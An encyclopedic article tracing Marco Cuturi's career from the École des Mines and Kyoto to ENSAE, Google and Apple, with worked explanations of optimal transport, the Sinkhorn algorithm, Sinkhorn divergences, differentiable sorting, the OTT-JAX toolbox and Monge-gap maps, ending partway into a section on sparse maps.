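# Marco Cuturi: a career in optimal transport, from Kyoto and ENSAE to steering generative models at Apple

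## Training, posts and honours, and the idea of optimal transport

Marco Cuturi is a French-trained machine learning researcher who has worked at Apple since January 2022. He is also a professor of statistics at ENSAE, a graduate school for statistics and economics near Paris. He studies optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Mathematicians had worked on the problem since the eighteenth century, but computing a solution was too slow for most large data sets. Cuturi is best known in the field for *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013), which introduced a much faster way to approximate the answer. More recently, he has co-authored two methods that use optimal transport to steer language and image models.

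### Career

Cuturi graduated from ENSAE in 2001, according to the school's *Marco CUTURI*, and took a master's degree at ENS Cachan. He then completed a doctorate at the École des Mines de Paris, an engineering school, in November 2005. Jean-Philippe Vert supervised him, and Vert's list of former students, Mines ParisTech's *JP's students and postdocs*, gives Cuturi's PhD years as 2002 to 2005.

Near the end of his doctorate, Cuturi was already working on how to compare two distributions, the question that would occupy him later. In *Semigroup Kernels on Measures*, Cuturi, Fukumizu and Vert (2005) built a family of kernels, which are functions that score how similar two objects are. Many learning algorithms use the data only through such scores. These kernels compared measures, or arrangements of mass over a set of points, and the score for a pair depended only on their sum. Optimal transport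 instead compares two measures by how far mass would have to move to turn one into the other. Cuturi gave two addresses on the paper, the École des Mines and the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo, where Kenji Fukumizu worked. He formally took up a post at the institute some months later.

His first-person biography, Khipu's *Marco Cuturi*, is the best guide to the years after his doctorate because it gives the start and end months of nearly every job. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the Tokyo institute from November 2005 to March 2007, then left research to work in finance from April 2007 to September 2008. The Org's *Marco Cuturi*, a profile in a directory of company staff, lists the finance job as associate at Credit Suisse – Modal Capital Partners. He remained interested in finance after leaving and published a book chapter on mean-reverting portfolios in 2016.

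He returned to academia in February 2009 as a lecturer in Princeton's department of operations research and financial engineering, and stayed until August 2010. LOGML's speaker biography, *Marco Cuturi*, lists the Princeton job as a postdoctoral position and rounds his time in finance up to two years, but Cuturi himself says he was a lecturer and had spent a year and a half in finance.

In September 2010 he moved to Kyoto University as an associate professor in the Graduate School of Informatics. He got tenure there in November 2013, the year *Sinkhorn Distances* appeared, and left in September 2016 for ENSAE, where he had graduated fifteen years before. He is a member of CREST, the school's research centre, and has taught a twelve-hour course on optimal transport covering the theory and its uses in machine learning.

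He has combined the professorship with work in industry since October 2018, when he went part-time at ENSAE and joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups. Fast Foundation's *Prof. Marco Cuturi*, a notice for a talk he gave in that period, lists him in a team called Combini at the Paris office. In January 2022 he left for Apple's Machine Learning Research team under Samy Bengio. Both ENSAE and CREST's *Marco CUTURI* still carry an older biography, out of date since that move, that describes him as a full-time Google researcher.

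### Titles and honours

Sources differ on his job title at Apple. The Org, a third-party directory, lists him as a Distinguished Engineer, a senior technical grade. StatMathAppli's *Marco Cuturi*, written for a French statistics meeting in September 2023, lists him as a research scientist, as does LOGML. The titles are compatible, since one is a company grade and the other a job description, but only The Org gives the higher one.

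Cuturi's professional recognition on record consists of positions of trust in academic publishing. As of 2023, StatMathAppli listed him as an associate editor of four journals: *Information and Inference*, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and two journals of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, on imaging and on the mathematics of data science. An associate editor picks the reviewers for a submitted paper and recommends whether to accept it. He has also been a senior area chair for NeurIPS and ICML, the two largest machine learning conferences. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers. He has been an area chair at two other conferences, AISTATS and ICLR, according to LOGML.

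In 2024 Cuturi led the eight-member committee that chose the best papers in the main track of NeurIPS (NeurIPS, 2024). Though not an award, the role is an honour of a sort, since conference organisers give it to people whose judgement they trust.

None of his biographies mentions a prize or fellowship of his own. *Sinkhorn Distances* ranks third on the website Paper Digest's March 2026 list of the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2013, but that is a citation ranking, not an award.

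### Moving sand

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2017) introduces the subject with a picture that goes back to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge. In it, a probability distribution is a pile of sand, high where an observation is likely and low where it is not. Two distributions are two piles with the same weight but different shapes. There are many ways to shovel the first pile into the shape of the second, and the cost of each depends on how much sand is moved and how far. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the way with the lowest cost.

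Monge wanted a function, called a transport map, that gives each point in the first pile one destination, so that the sand that arrives forms the second pile exactly. Such a map may not exist. For example, if a one-kilogram heap sits at position 2, and half a kilogram is needed at position 1 and half at position 3, no map works, because a map has to send the whole heap to one place.

The way out came in the 1940s. As Carlier, Cuturi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Transport meets Probability, Statistics and Machine Learning*, recount, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich relaxed Monge's problem by replacing the map with a transport plan. A plan is a table with a row for each source point and a column for each target point. The entry P_ij is the amount of mass that goes from source i to target j, and it may be any number from zero up, so a heap can split. Each row must add up to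 the mass a_i that is available at source i. Each column must add up to the mass b_j that target j needs. If C_ij is the cost of moving one unit from i to j, the problem is to

minimise Σ_ij C_ij P_ij, subject to Σ_j P_ij = a_i, Σ_i P_ij = b_j and P_ij ≥ 0.

The total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of P, so this is a linear program. Reliable algorithms for such problems have existed since the mid-twentieth century. A plan exists as long as the two piles weigh the same.

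### An example on a line

Take three grains of equal weight at positions 1, 2 and 3, and three places to fill, at 8, 4 and 6. Let the cost of a move be the square of its distance. The possible moves then cost:

| | to 4 | to 6 | to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| from 2 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| from 3 | 1 | 9 | 25 |

Matching the grains to the places in the order listed sends 1 to 8, 2 to 4 and 3 to 6, for a total of 49 + 4 + 9 = 62. Matching them in sorted order sends 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8, for a total of 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. The other four possible matchings have totals of 54, 54, 62 and 66, so the sorted matching has the smallest. Splitting grains would not lower the total further, because with equal weights every transport plan is a mixture of these six matchings, and its total is the corresponding average of theirs.

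On a line, matching in sorted order always gives the smallest total, because crossing paths add to it. In the listed matching, grain 1 goes to 8 and grain 2 goes to 4, so grain 1 passes grain 2. Swapping their destinations lowers the total from 62 to 54. Grain 2 now goes to 8 and grain 3 to 6, so their paths cross too, and undoing that crossing lowers the total to 50. In general, undoing a crossing between sources x < x′ and targets y < y′ saves 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y), which is always positive. When no crossings are left, the matching is the sorted one.

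The argument works for any cost that grows faster and faster with distance, as the square does. If the cost is the distance itself, sorting still gives an optimum, but it may not be the only one. In this example, the sorted and listed matchings both have a total cost of 12.

Cuturi has also used the connection in the other direction: in the talk that Fast Foundation announced, he treated sorting as a special case of optimal transport to make a version of ranking that neural networks can use in training. Networks learn by measuring how their output shifts when each number inside them changes slightly. Ordinary ranking doesn't work for this, because a small change either leaves the order as it was or flips it suddenly.

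### From a cost to a distance

The least transport cost also measures how far apart two distributions are. If each grain in the example weighs one third, so that each pile weighs 1, the least cost is 50/3, or about 16.7. Taking the square root, to undo the squaring of the distances, gives a Wasserstein distance of about 4.08. If the cost is plain distance instead, no root is needed, and the result is exactly 4. Computer scientists often call this version the earth mover's distance.

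Optimal transport is useful for data because it takes account of where things are. In a 2021 thesis, summarised in Institut Louis Bachelier's *CUTURI Marco*, François-Pierre Paty compares it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. That divergence compares the probabilities the two distributions give to the same point. The piles at 1, 2, 3 and at 4, 6, 8 have no point in common, so their divergence is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the second pile were at 104, 106 and 108. The Wasserstein distance would rise from about 4 to about 104, so an algorithm that moves one pile towards the other can use it to measure progress.

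A map contains more than a distance does. The sorted matching sends 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8, and the function T(x) = 2x + 2 does exactly the same. It also has an answer for points that were not in the data: a new grain at 2.5 would go to 7. For smooth distributions on a line, the sorting rule turns into a rule about ranks, in which the point with a tenth of the source mass to its left goes to the point with a tenth of the target mass to its left, and likewise for every other fraction. If both distributions are bell curves, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the rule reduces to a straight line:

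T(x) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(x − m₁).

The three grains happen to fit this formula too. Their mean moves from 2 to 6 and their spread doubles, so the formula again gives 2x + 2.

Such exact formulas are rare, and the two standard cases are one-dimensional distributions and bell curves, according to a 2020 abstract. Points in a plane, or images with thousands of pixels, have no left-to-right order to sort by. Trying every matching is impractical, since even twenty grains can be matched in more than two billion billion ways. The remaining option is the linear program, which Cuturi said in 2013 required a prohibitive amount of computation for histograms with more than a few hundred bins.

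### Activations and steering

Cuturi's recent work on steering uses the easy, one-dimensional case of optimal transport. A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Activation steering changes a model's output by altering some of these activations while the model runs, without retraining its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A single activation, recorded over many prompts, gives a set of values on a line, like the grains at 1, 2 and 3. Recording the same activation over prompts that have some wanted quality gives a second set, and a transport map can move values from the first set to the second. Activation Transport (AcT), which Cuturi and six co-authors published at ICLR 2025 according to the listing at IP Paris, fits such maps. Its successor, LinEAS, trains the maps for all of a network's layers together.

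## Sinkhorn distances: making optimal transport fast to compute

Cuturi worked on optimal transport for about seven years before he found a fast way to approximate it. He came to it through kernels, the similarity scores he had studied during his doctorate. Support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier, need a kernel to be positive definite, which roughly means that the scores behave like dot products of vectors, so the algorithm can treat texts or images as points in a space. A common way to make a kernel from a distance is to take e^(−distance), which is 1 for identical objects and close to 0 for very different ones. With the optimal transport distance, the resulting kernel is not always positive definite.

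### Summing over every plan

In *The generating function of the polytope of transport matrices U(r,c)* (2006), Cuturi got around this with a kernel that sums e^(−cost) over all the transport plans that move whole units of mass, instead of using only the lowest-cost plan. Low-cost plans add the most to the sum, so two histograms score high if there are many fairly low-cost ways to turn one into the other. He took the idea from Vert, his former supervisor, who had compared protein sequences by summing over all the ways to align them.

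The sum is easy to picture in a small case. In *Positivity and Transportation*, Cuturi (2012) describes a village where two bakeries make 7 and 23 loaves a day and two restaurants need 12 and 18. The number of loaves the smaller bakery sends to the first restaurant determines all the other deliveries. It can be anything from 0 to 7, so there are eight plans and the kernel has eight terms. The number of plans grows very quickly with more bins, and in 2006 exact computation was feasible only up to about five bins. The next year, in a follow-up, *Permanents, Transportation Polytopes and Positive Definite Kernels on Histograms*, Cuturi proved that the number of plans alone is also a positive definite kernel, but counting them is hard too.

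The same idea did work for time series. In *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006) compared pairs of speech recordings by summing over all the ways to align them. A simple recursion computes that sum as quickly as it would find the single best alignment. On recordings of nine similar-sounding letters, such as B, D and P, the kernel misclassified 5.4% of the test recordings, against 11.5% for a kernel built on the best alignment alone.

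No such recursion was available for transport plans. In 2012 Cuturi still called the full sum over plans intractable and proposed summing over a sample of them instead. He also described the sum there as a soft minimum, because −log Σ e^(−cost) is a smooth approximation of the lowest cost, and every plan contributes a little to it. The 2013 method also smooths the minimum, but by changing the criterion for a good plan, so it needs no sum over plans. Cuturi does not cite his kernel papers in *Sinkhorn Distances*, so the link between them is an inference from the mathematics.

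### Learning the costs

Until 2011, users of transport distances had to choose the costs of moving mass between bins themselves. In *Ground Metric Learning* (2011), Cuturi and David Avis, a colleague at Kyoto, learned these costs from labelled examples.

In the journal version, Cuturi and Avis (2014) show why the costs matter with an example of three images reduced to four colours. One image is mostly dark red, another mostly light red and the third mostly dark blue. Compared colour by colour, the dark red image is equally far from the other two. But if a change of shade costs 1 and a change between red and blue costs at least 2, the transport cost from the dark red image is 72 to the light red one and at least 120 to the blue one.

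Their algorithm adjusts the costs in small steps to bring histograms from the same class closer together and move those from different classes apart. The direction of each step comes from the optimal plans for many pairs of histograms. In the 2011 experiments, each task had 60 training images, which make 1,770 pairs, and the program had to solve transport problems for these pairs repeatedly. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) reported that the method beat standard histogram distances on image data, but Cuturi and Avis wrote of its "heavy computational price tag".

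To find a good starting point with little computation, Cuturi and Avis replaced each optimal plan with a table whose entries are r_i c_j, where r_i is the mass at source i and c_j the mass needed at target j. Every source splits its mass among the targets in the same proportions, regardless of the transport cost. This plan has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the mass is. They noted that it overestimates the distance between similar histograms. Two years later, Cuturi found a way to move smoothly between this table and the optimal plan.

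### Entropic regularization

The exact solvers available in 2013 took at least on the order of d³ log d steps to compare two histograms with d bins, so doubling the number of bins multiplied the work by more than eight. Cuturi wrote that computing one distance could take more than a few seconds with a few hundred bins. A kernel classifier needs the distance between every pair of training examples. Ten thousand examples make about fifty million pairs, which would take more than a year and a half at one second each.

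Cuturi also had doubts about the optimal plan. It has at most 2d − 1 nonzero entries, which for 400-pixel images means at most 799 out of 160,000. He regarded such a plan as an outlier and argued that a smoother plan with a low transport cost would give a better comparison.

He therefore changed the problem to

minimise ⟨P, M⟩ − ε h(P) over all transport plans P.

Here M is the table of costs, ⟨P, M⟩ is the plan's total cost, as in the linear program, and h(P) = −Σ_ij P_ij log P_ij is its entropy. The weight ε sets how strongly the objective favors spread-out plans. The solution approaches an optimal plan for the linear program as ε shrinks to zero, and the table with entries r_i c_j as ε grows.

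The entropy term makes the problem strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution. To find its form, attach a multiplier α_i to each row constraint and β_j to each column constraint, and set the derivative for each entry to zero:

M_ij + ε(log P_ij + 1) + α_i + β_j = 0.

Solving for P_ij gives

P_ij = e^(−1/2 − α_i/ε) · e^(−M_ij/ε) · e^(−1/2 − β_j/ε).

The left factor depends only on the row, and the right factor only on the column. With the names u_i and v_j for these factors, and K for the table of e^(−M_ij/ε), the solution is

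P = diag(u) K diag(v).

The plan is the fixed table K with each row and each column multiplied by its own number. For the 400-pixel images, that leaves 800 numbers to find instead of 160,000.

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by alternating two steps, starting with every v_j equal to 1:

1. Set u_i = r_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j, which gives every row the required sum.
2. Set v_j = c_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i, which gives every column the required sum.

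Correcting the column totals makes the row totals wrong again, but by less each time, and the table converges to the solution. Both steps multiply a matrix by a vector and then divide, which graphics processors do very quickly. One run can also compare a histogram with many others at once.

### A worked example

Suppose two bins hold masses r = (0.7, 0.3) and need to hold c = (0.4, 0.6). Moving a unit of mass between bins costs 1, and leaving it in place costs 0. The lowest-cost plan leaves as much mass as possible in place and moves 0.3 from the first bin to the second, so the exact cost is 0.30.

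With ε = 0.5, K has 1 on the diagonal and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 off it. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

| | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K) | 1, 0.135 | 0.135, 1 | 1.135, 1.135 | 1.135, 1.135 |
| Rescale rows | 0.617, 0.083 | 0.036, 0.264 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.652, 0.348 |
| Rescale columns | 0.378, 0.144 | 0.022, 0.456 | 0.522, 0.478 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Rescale rows | 0.507, 0.193 | 0.014, 0.286 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.521, 0.479 |
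| Rescale columns | 0.389, 0.242 | 0.011, 0.358 | 0.631, 0.369 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| After five rounds | 0.393, 0.306 | 0.007, 0.294 | 0.699, 0.301 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Limit | 0.393, 0.307 | 0.007, 0.293 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The final plan has a transport cost of 0.307 + 0.007, or about 0.314. It wastefully moves a little mass from the second bin to the first, and moves extra mass the other way to compensate. This adds 0.014 to the cost, but it also raises the entropy by 0.035, which lowers the regularized objective by 0.017 at ε = 0.5.

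The plan's transport cost rises with ε. It is about 0.376 at ε = 1 and 0.50 at ε = 5, and it tends to 0.54, the cost of the table with entries r_i c_j.

A smaller ε brings the answer closer to the exact one but can slow the algorithm down. For ε = 0.5 in this example, a 1989 bound by Franklin and Lorenz, which Cuturi cites, guarantees that each round reduces the error, measured on a suitable scale, to at most 58% of its previous value. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 99.98%, which guarantees almost no improvement per round. If ε is very small, the computer rounds some entries of K to zero, and the method fails.

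### Whether it is a distance

Cuturi gave the name "Sinkhorn distance" to a slightly different quantity, the lowest cost among plans whose entropy is above a fixed threshold. He proved that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through another histogram is never shorter than the direct route. The algorithm computes the version with a fixed ε. For any pair of histograms, some ε gives the same answer as the threshold, but that ε differs from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't apply when ε is fixed. In a June 2013 preprint of the paper, Cuturi also called the computed quantity a Sinkhorn distance, "despite the fact that it is not provably a distance". In the published version, he called it the dual-Sinkhorn divergence.

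Both versions can also give a histogram a positive distance from itself. In the example above, the distance from r = (0.7, 0.3) to itself should be zero, but at ε = 0.5 it is about 0.108. For the threshold version, Cuturi simply set the distance between identical histograms to zero. Later researchers corrected the bias with Sinkhorn divergences.

### Experiments

Cuturi tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He treated each image as a histogram over a grid of 20 × 20 pixels and used the straight-line distance between pixels as the cost. He then used a support vector machine to classify the digits, with samples of 3,000 to 25,000 images. For each sample size he averaged the results of 24 runs, each time training on a quarter of the images and testing on the rest.

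The regularized distance gave fewer classification errors than the exact transport distance and four standard ways of comparing histograms. Cuturi stopped the Sinkhorn algorithm after only 20 rounds. The best ε was usually one ninth of the median distance between pixels, so the regularization was substantial. The result is encouraging, but Cuturi himself called the evidence preliminary. It comes from one data set and one type of classifier, and he tuned ε on the training images, whereas the exact distance has no such setting.

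He also measured how far the regularized values were from the exact ones on 1,600 pairs of digits. In the preprint, they stayed about 10% too high even when the regularization was weak. In the published version, the median gap was 3.4% at ε = 1/50 and 1.2% at ε = 1/100. He had tightened the algorithm's stopping rule by then, which may partly explain the improvement. He wrote in the preprint that he did not expect the gap to be small at the values of ε that worked best for classification, and did not think it needed to be.

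The speed figures changed as well. The preprint claims that, for large histograms, the method was more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor, and about ten times faster still on a graphics card. These timings used a loose stopping rule. The published paper uses the stricter rule and different random costs, and claims only a gain of "several orders of magnitude". The exact solvers were compiled C programs and Cuturi's was a Matlab script, so programming language is unlikely to explain the gap.

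How the running time grows with the number of bins, d, matters more than any single ratio. The number of rounds did not seem to depend on d, so the total time grew roughly as d². In the published tests, d ranged from 64 to 2,048. Over that range, d² grows about 1,000-fold and d³ about 33,000-fold.

### What was already known

Most of the ideas behind Sinkhorn distances were decades old, and Cuturi credits their sources. In 1967 Richard Sinkhorn published his theorem on rescaling matrices and, with Paul Knopp, a paper on the algorithm. In 1969 Alan Wilson used entropy to predict traffic, because people's actual trips are more spread out than in the optimal transport plan. Cuturi describes the formula diag(u) K diag(v) as well known in transport theory and cites a 1990 book by Erlander and Stewart for it. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*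 (Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) traces the entropic penalty back further, at least to work by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1931.

Cuturi saw that a tool for modelling traffic could solve the problem of slow transport distances in machine learning. He also proved the triangle inequality for the threshold version, wrote an implementation that handles many histograms at once on graphics cards, and showed experimentally that the approximation was good enough to be useful.

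### A guarantee four years later

The 2013 paper has no proof that the method reaches a given accuracy in a given time. Altschuler and colleagues at MIT supplied one in 2017. They proved that, for histograms with n bins and an allowed error δ, the Sinkhorn algorithm with a small repair at the end finds a valid plan whose cost is within δ of the optimum. The time needed grows as n²/δ³, apart from a logarithmic factor and a factor for the largest cost. They call this near-linear because the cost table has n² entries, so just reading it takes time proportional to n². But halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by eight.

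Their proof tracks a quantity that falls with every rescaling, and falls more when the row or column sums are further from their targets. This quantity can fall only by a limited amount in total, so the sums cannot stay far off for many steps. The algorithm stops before the sums are exactly right, so the repair scales down the rows and columns that are too heavy, then spreads the missing mass over the ones that are too light.

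The same analysis led them to a variant called Greenkhorn, which at each step rescales only the row or column whose sum is furthest from its target. In their tests on MNIST images, it clearly outperformed Sinkhorn's algorithm.

The guarantee requires a much smaller ε than Cuturi had used. For n = 400 bins and an allowed error δ of 0.01, the formula ε = δ/(4 log n) gives about 0.0004. Cuturi usually used about 0.11 for the digits, with costs scaled to a median of 1.

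## From distances to maps: collaborators, textbook and software

The Sinkhorn algorithm made a single transport distance fast to approximate. Cuturi and his collaborators then used the algorithm inside larger problems that require computing thousands of distances, or how a distance changes when the data shift slightly. Over time their interest moved from the distance to the transport map, because a map also gives a destination for points not in the data.

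### Averaging distributions

The ordinary average of two piles of sand puts both on the table at half weight. For the grains at 1, 2 and 3 and the places at 4, 6 and 8, it has six half-grains, one at each of those positions. An average that takes account of distance should lie between the two piles. Martial Agueh and Guillaume Carlier defined such an average in 2011, the Wasserstein barycenter. It is the distribution μ that minimises

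(1/N) Σ_i W(μ, ν_i)²,

where ν_1, …, ν_N are the distributions to average and W is the Wasserstein distance. On a line, the barycenter averages positions in sorted order, so the two piles have a barycenter of three whole grains at 2.5, 4 and 5.5.

Points in the plane have no sorted order to use. In *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2013), Cuturi and Arnaud Doucet, then a statistician at Oxford, gave two algorithms for the general case. The paper appeared at ICML in 2014.

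One algorithm fixes a set of points, such as the pixels of an image, and searches for the mass the barycenter should have at each. Solving the transport problem between the current guess and ν_i also gives a value for every pixel, which measures how much the transport cost would rise with a little more mass there. The algorithm averages these values over all N distributions, shifts mass from pixels with high averages to pixels with low ones, and repeats. The objective is convex in the masses, so any local minimum is also a global one. Exact solvers would have to solve N linear programs at each step. With entropic regularization, the values come from the logarithms of the row factors u_i, which the Sinkhorn algorithm computes anyway.

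The other algorithm can also move the points. It alternates between adjusting the masses and moving each point to the average of the places its mass goes to. With a single target distribution and no limits on the masses, this is k-means, the standard clustering method. Like k-means, it may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

Cuturi and Doucet tried the first algorithm on 50,000 handwritten digits, randomly resized and shifted around a larger grid. After 60 steps, the barycenter of about 5,000 versions of a digit was recognisable. Computing each barycenter took about two hours on a graphics card. They tried the second algorithm on US census data for 57,647 places, looking for 48 centres to each serve an equal share of the country's income or population. This algorithm took 12.5 seconds on one processor core, while a standard transport solver would have needed about an hour for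 a single step.

These answers are approximate, and exact ones are infeasible to compute for large problems in many dimensions. Two later theorems, both cited in *Closing the Gap* (2025), show that computing a barycenter exactly is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time if the dimension is fixed.

### Correcting the distance from a distribution to itself

As the two-bin example showed, the regularized cost of moving a distribution to itself is above zero, because the Sinkhorn algorithm gives every entry of the plan some mass. This flaw matters when a program minimizes the cost.

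The distribution closest to a target then differs from the target. With a very large ε, every source point spreads its mass over all the target points in the same proportions. If the cost is squared distance, the source distribution with the lowest cost has all its mass at the target's mean. A generative model trained to minimize this cost would produce the same average image every time.

Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017), in *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences*, removed the bias by subtracting the cost of moving each distribution to itself. With W_ε for the transport cost of the regularized plan, and in the halved form that later papers use, the Sinkhorn divergence is

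S_ε(μ, ν) = W_ε(μ, ν) − ½ W_ε(μ, μ) − ½ W_ε(ν, ν).

If μ and ν are equal, the three terms cancel and the divergence is zero. In the earlier example with two bins, moving r = (0.7, 0.3) to c = (0.4, 0.6) at ε = 0.5 cost 0.314. The self-terms are 0.108 for r and 0.116 for c, and subtracting their average, 0.112, gives a divergence of about 0.202. The exact cost is 0.30, so at this ε the correction makes the estimate of the cost worse. For training a model, the position of the minimum matters more than the accuracy of that estimate.

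Genevay and her co-authors could not yet prove that the divergence is never negative. *The Monge Gap* (Uscidda and Cuturi, 2023) credits the proof to a 2019 paper by Jean Feydy and colleagues. The proof applies to a version of the divergence that keeps the entropy term in W_ε, and to cost functions that meet certain conditions, as squared distance does.

The divergence also approaches two older measures, the exact transport cost as the weight ε shrinks and a maximum mean discrepancy as ε grows. The discrepancy compares average similarities within and between two samples. The exact transport cost is hard to estimate from samples when the data has many dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2^d times as much data in d dimensions, or 1,024 times for d = 10, whereas the discrepancy needs only four times as much in any dimension. Genevay and colleagues found in experiments that their divergence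 behaved like the discrepancy unless ε was very small.

To train a generator, they draw a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones, compute the costs between them, and run a fixed number of Sinkhorn rounds. Each round consists of multiplications and divisions, so standard software can calculate how each weight in the generator affected the final cost.

### The same flaw in time series

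Cuturi's main work outside transport had the same flaw and later got the same fix. Dynamic time warping stretches two series in time to find their best alignment, then uses the cost of that alignment to compare them. *Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017) replaced the lowest cost with a soft minimum over all alignments, −γ log Σ e^(−cost/γ), where γ sets the amount of smoothing. The sum over alignments comes from the speech kernel of 2006. The soft minimum changes gradually with the data, so it can serve as a training objective, and it clearly beat earlier methods at averaging and clustering series.

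However, soft-DTW can be negative, because the soft minimum of several zeros is below zero. For example, two identical, constant series of length two have three possible alignments, all with cost 0, so their soft-DTW value at γ = 1 is −log 3, or about −1.1. A series may also have a lower value with a different series than with itself. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) fixed both problems by subtracting half of each series' soft-DTW value with itself.

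### Sorting with useful gradients

At Google, Cuturi applied regularized transport to ranking. A ranking step normally gives a neural network no training signal, because the gradient of a rank is zero almost everywhere. In *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport*, Cuturi, Teboul and Vert (2019) treated ranking as transport from the numbers being ranked to a row of increasing milestones. The exact plan sends the smallest number to the first milestone, the next to the second, and so on. The regularized plan splits each number among several milestones. A number's soft rank is the average of those milestones' positions, weighted by the share of the number's mass that each receives.

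Two numbers are enough to see the effect. Take milestones at 0 and 1, squared distance as the cost, and a gap d between the numbers. The soft rank of the smaller number works out to

1 + 1/(1 + e^(d/ε)).

At ε = 0.1, the soft rank is about 1.12 for a gap of 0.2 and 1.27 for a gap of 0.1, and it reaches 1.5 when the numbers are equal. The ordinary rank is 1 for any gap above zero. Because the soft rank changes with the gap, a training program can use its gradient to determine which way to adjust the numbers. If ε is 0.01, the soft rank at a gap of 0.2 differs from 1 by about two billionths, and the gradient is again too small to be useful. Choosing ε means balancing accurate ranks against useful gradients.

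The number of milestones can differ from the number of values. Three milestones, with weights of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.65, are enough to estimate a 30% quantile. The middle one gets the values near the quantile, and their average is the estimate.

In one experiment, a network learned to sort pictures of four-digit numbers, with only their correct order as the training signal. With five numbers at a time, it got the whole order right in 81.1% of cases, against 79.0% for the better version of NeuralSort, a rival method. With fifteen, the figures were 12.6% and 12.2%, and the paper describes the two methods as on par. In another experiment, networks were trained to minimise a quantile of their errors. The soft quantile lowered training errors on most data sets but often did not lower test errors. On one data set, the median training error fell from 0.27 to 0.06 while the median test error rose from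 0.30 to 0.32.

Faster methods followed, including FastSort. According to *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), FastSort takes only about n log n steps for n numbers, but it does not produce the table matching numbers to positions, which some applications need.

### The textbook, the software and three students

By 2019 the methods were scattered over dozens of papers. *Computational Optimal Transport*, a 253-page textbook by Peyré and Cuturi published that year in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Machine Learning*, collected them in a common notation and added practical advice. The sorting paper, for instance, cites the book for a way to run the Sinkhorn algorithm on logarithms, which keeps entries of the table from rounding to zero when ε is small.

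In *Optimal Transport Tools (OTT)*, Cuturi, Meng-Papaxanthos and colleagues (2022) introduced OTT-JAX, a free Python toolbox built on JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. JAX runs programs on graphics cards and differentiates them automatically, so users can put a transport problem inside a larger model and train the whole model. The toolbox covers barycenters and soft sorting, as well as Gromov–Wasserstein problems, which match two sets of points in different spaces by comparing the distances within each set. One demonstration matches a flat spiral to a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions.

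Much of the engineering goes into avoiding large tables of costs. Two sets of 100,000 points have ten billion pairwise costs. If the cost is squared distance and the points have 50 coordinates, this table is the product of two thin ones with 52 columns each, about ten million numbers in all. The toolbox can work with the thin tables without building the large one.

Meyer Scetbon, one of Cuturi's doctoral students, applied the same idea to the transport plan, looking only for plans that are themselves products of thin tables. Two other doctoral students worked on the difficulty of transport in many dimensions. François-Pierre Paty looked for the low-dimensional projection in which two distributions are hardest to transport onto each other, and Boris Muzellec took plans that are optimal in a projection and extended them to the full space.

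Researchers who build competing solvers still cite this work. *cuRegOT* (2026), a paper on a solver for graphics cards, cites the textbook and OTT-JAX, and *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) cites the textbook. These citations show that specialists know the work, but not how many people use the software.

### Learning a map

Biologists had a strong reason to want maps as well as distances. They would like to measure the same cell before and after treating it with a drug, but the measurement usually destroys the cell. So they have one sample of untreated cells and another of different, treated cells. A transport map from the first sample to the second is a guess at what the drug would do to each untreated cell. Cuturi worked on such problems with Charlotte Bunne and Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich, and ML Anthology, an index of machine learning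 papers, lists three joint papers from 2022 and 2023. One presents a way to train maps that depend on a condition, such as the drug or its dose.

Many researchers built these maps on a theorem by Yann Brenier. For squared distance, the best map between smooth distributions is the gradient of a convex function, which is the many-dimensional counterpart of sorted order. They therefore used networks that can represent only convex functions. Uscidda and Cuturi found these networks hard to train, and proposed letting any network learn the map while penalising it for inefficiency. The penalty is the Monge gap:

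(average cost of moving x to T(x)) − (least cost of transport between the same start and end points).

In the example of the three grains, the map that sends 1 to 8, 2 to 4 and 3 to 6 has a total cost of 62. The best map to the same three places is the sorted one, which has a total cost of 50 and a gap of zero. Each grain has a weight of one third, so the first map has a gap of (62 − 50)/3 = 4. The network is trained to minimise the gap plus a measure of how far its output is from the target distribution. Penalising the cost itself would not work as well, because even the best map has a positive cost, which the network could lower by stopping short of the target.

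On artificial distributions with a known best map, the method beat all its rivals in 16 or more dimensions. It also beat convex networks at predicting how cancer cells respond to treatment, across 34 treatments in one data set and 9 in another. A plain network without the penalty came second. The score measured how closely the predicted population resembled real treated cells, so it could not test whether the prediction for any individual cell was right. The two leading methods had also trained on nearly the same quantity as the score, which may have helped them.

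### Maps that move few features

A map that changes thousands of genes at once is hard to interpret. Cuturi, Klein and Ablin (2023), in *Monge, Bregman and Occam*, made maps simpler by changing the cost of a move z to

½ Σ_k z_k² + γ Σ_k |z_k|,

where k runs over the features. The second term charges for every feature that moves, even slightly, and γ sets the charge.

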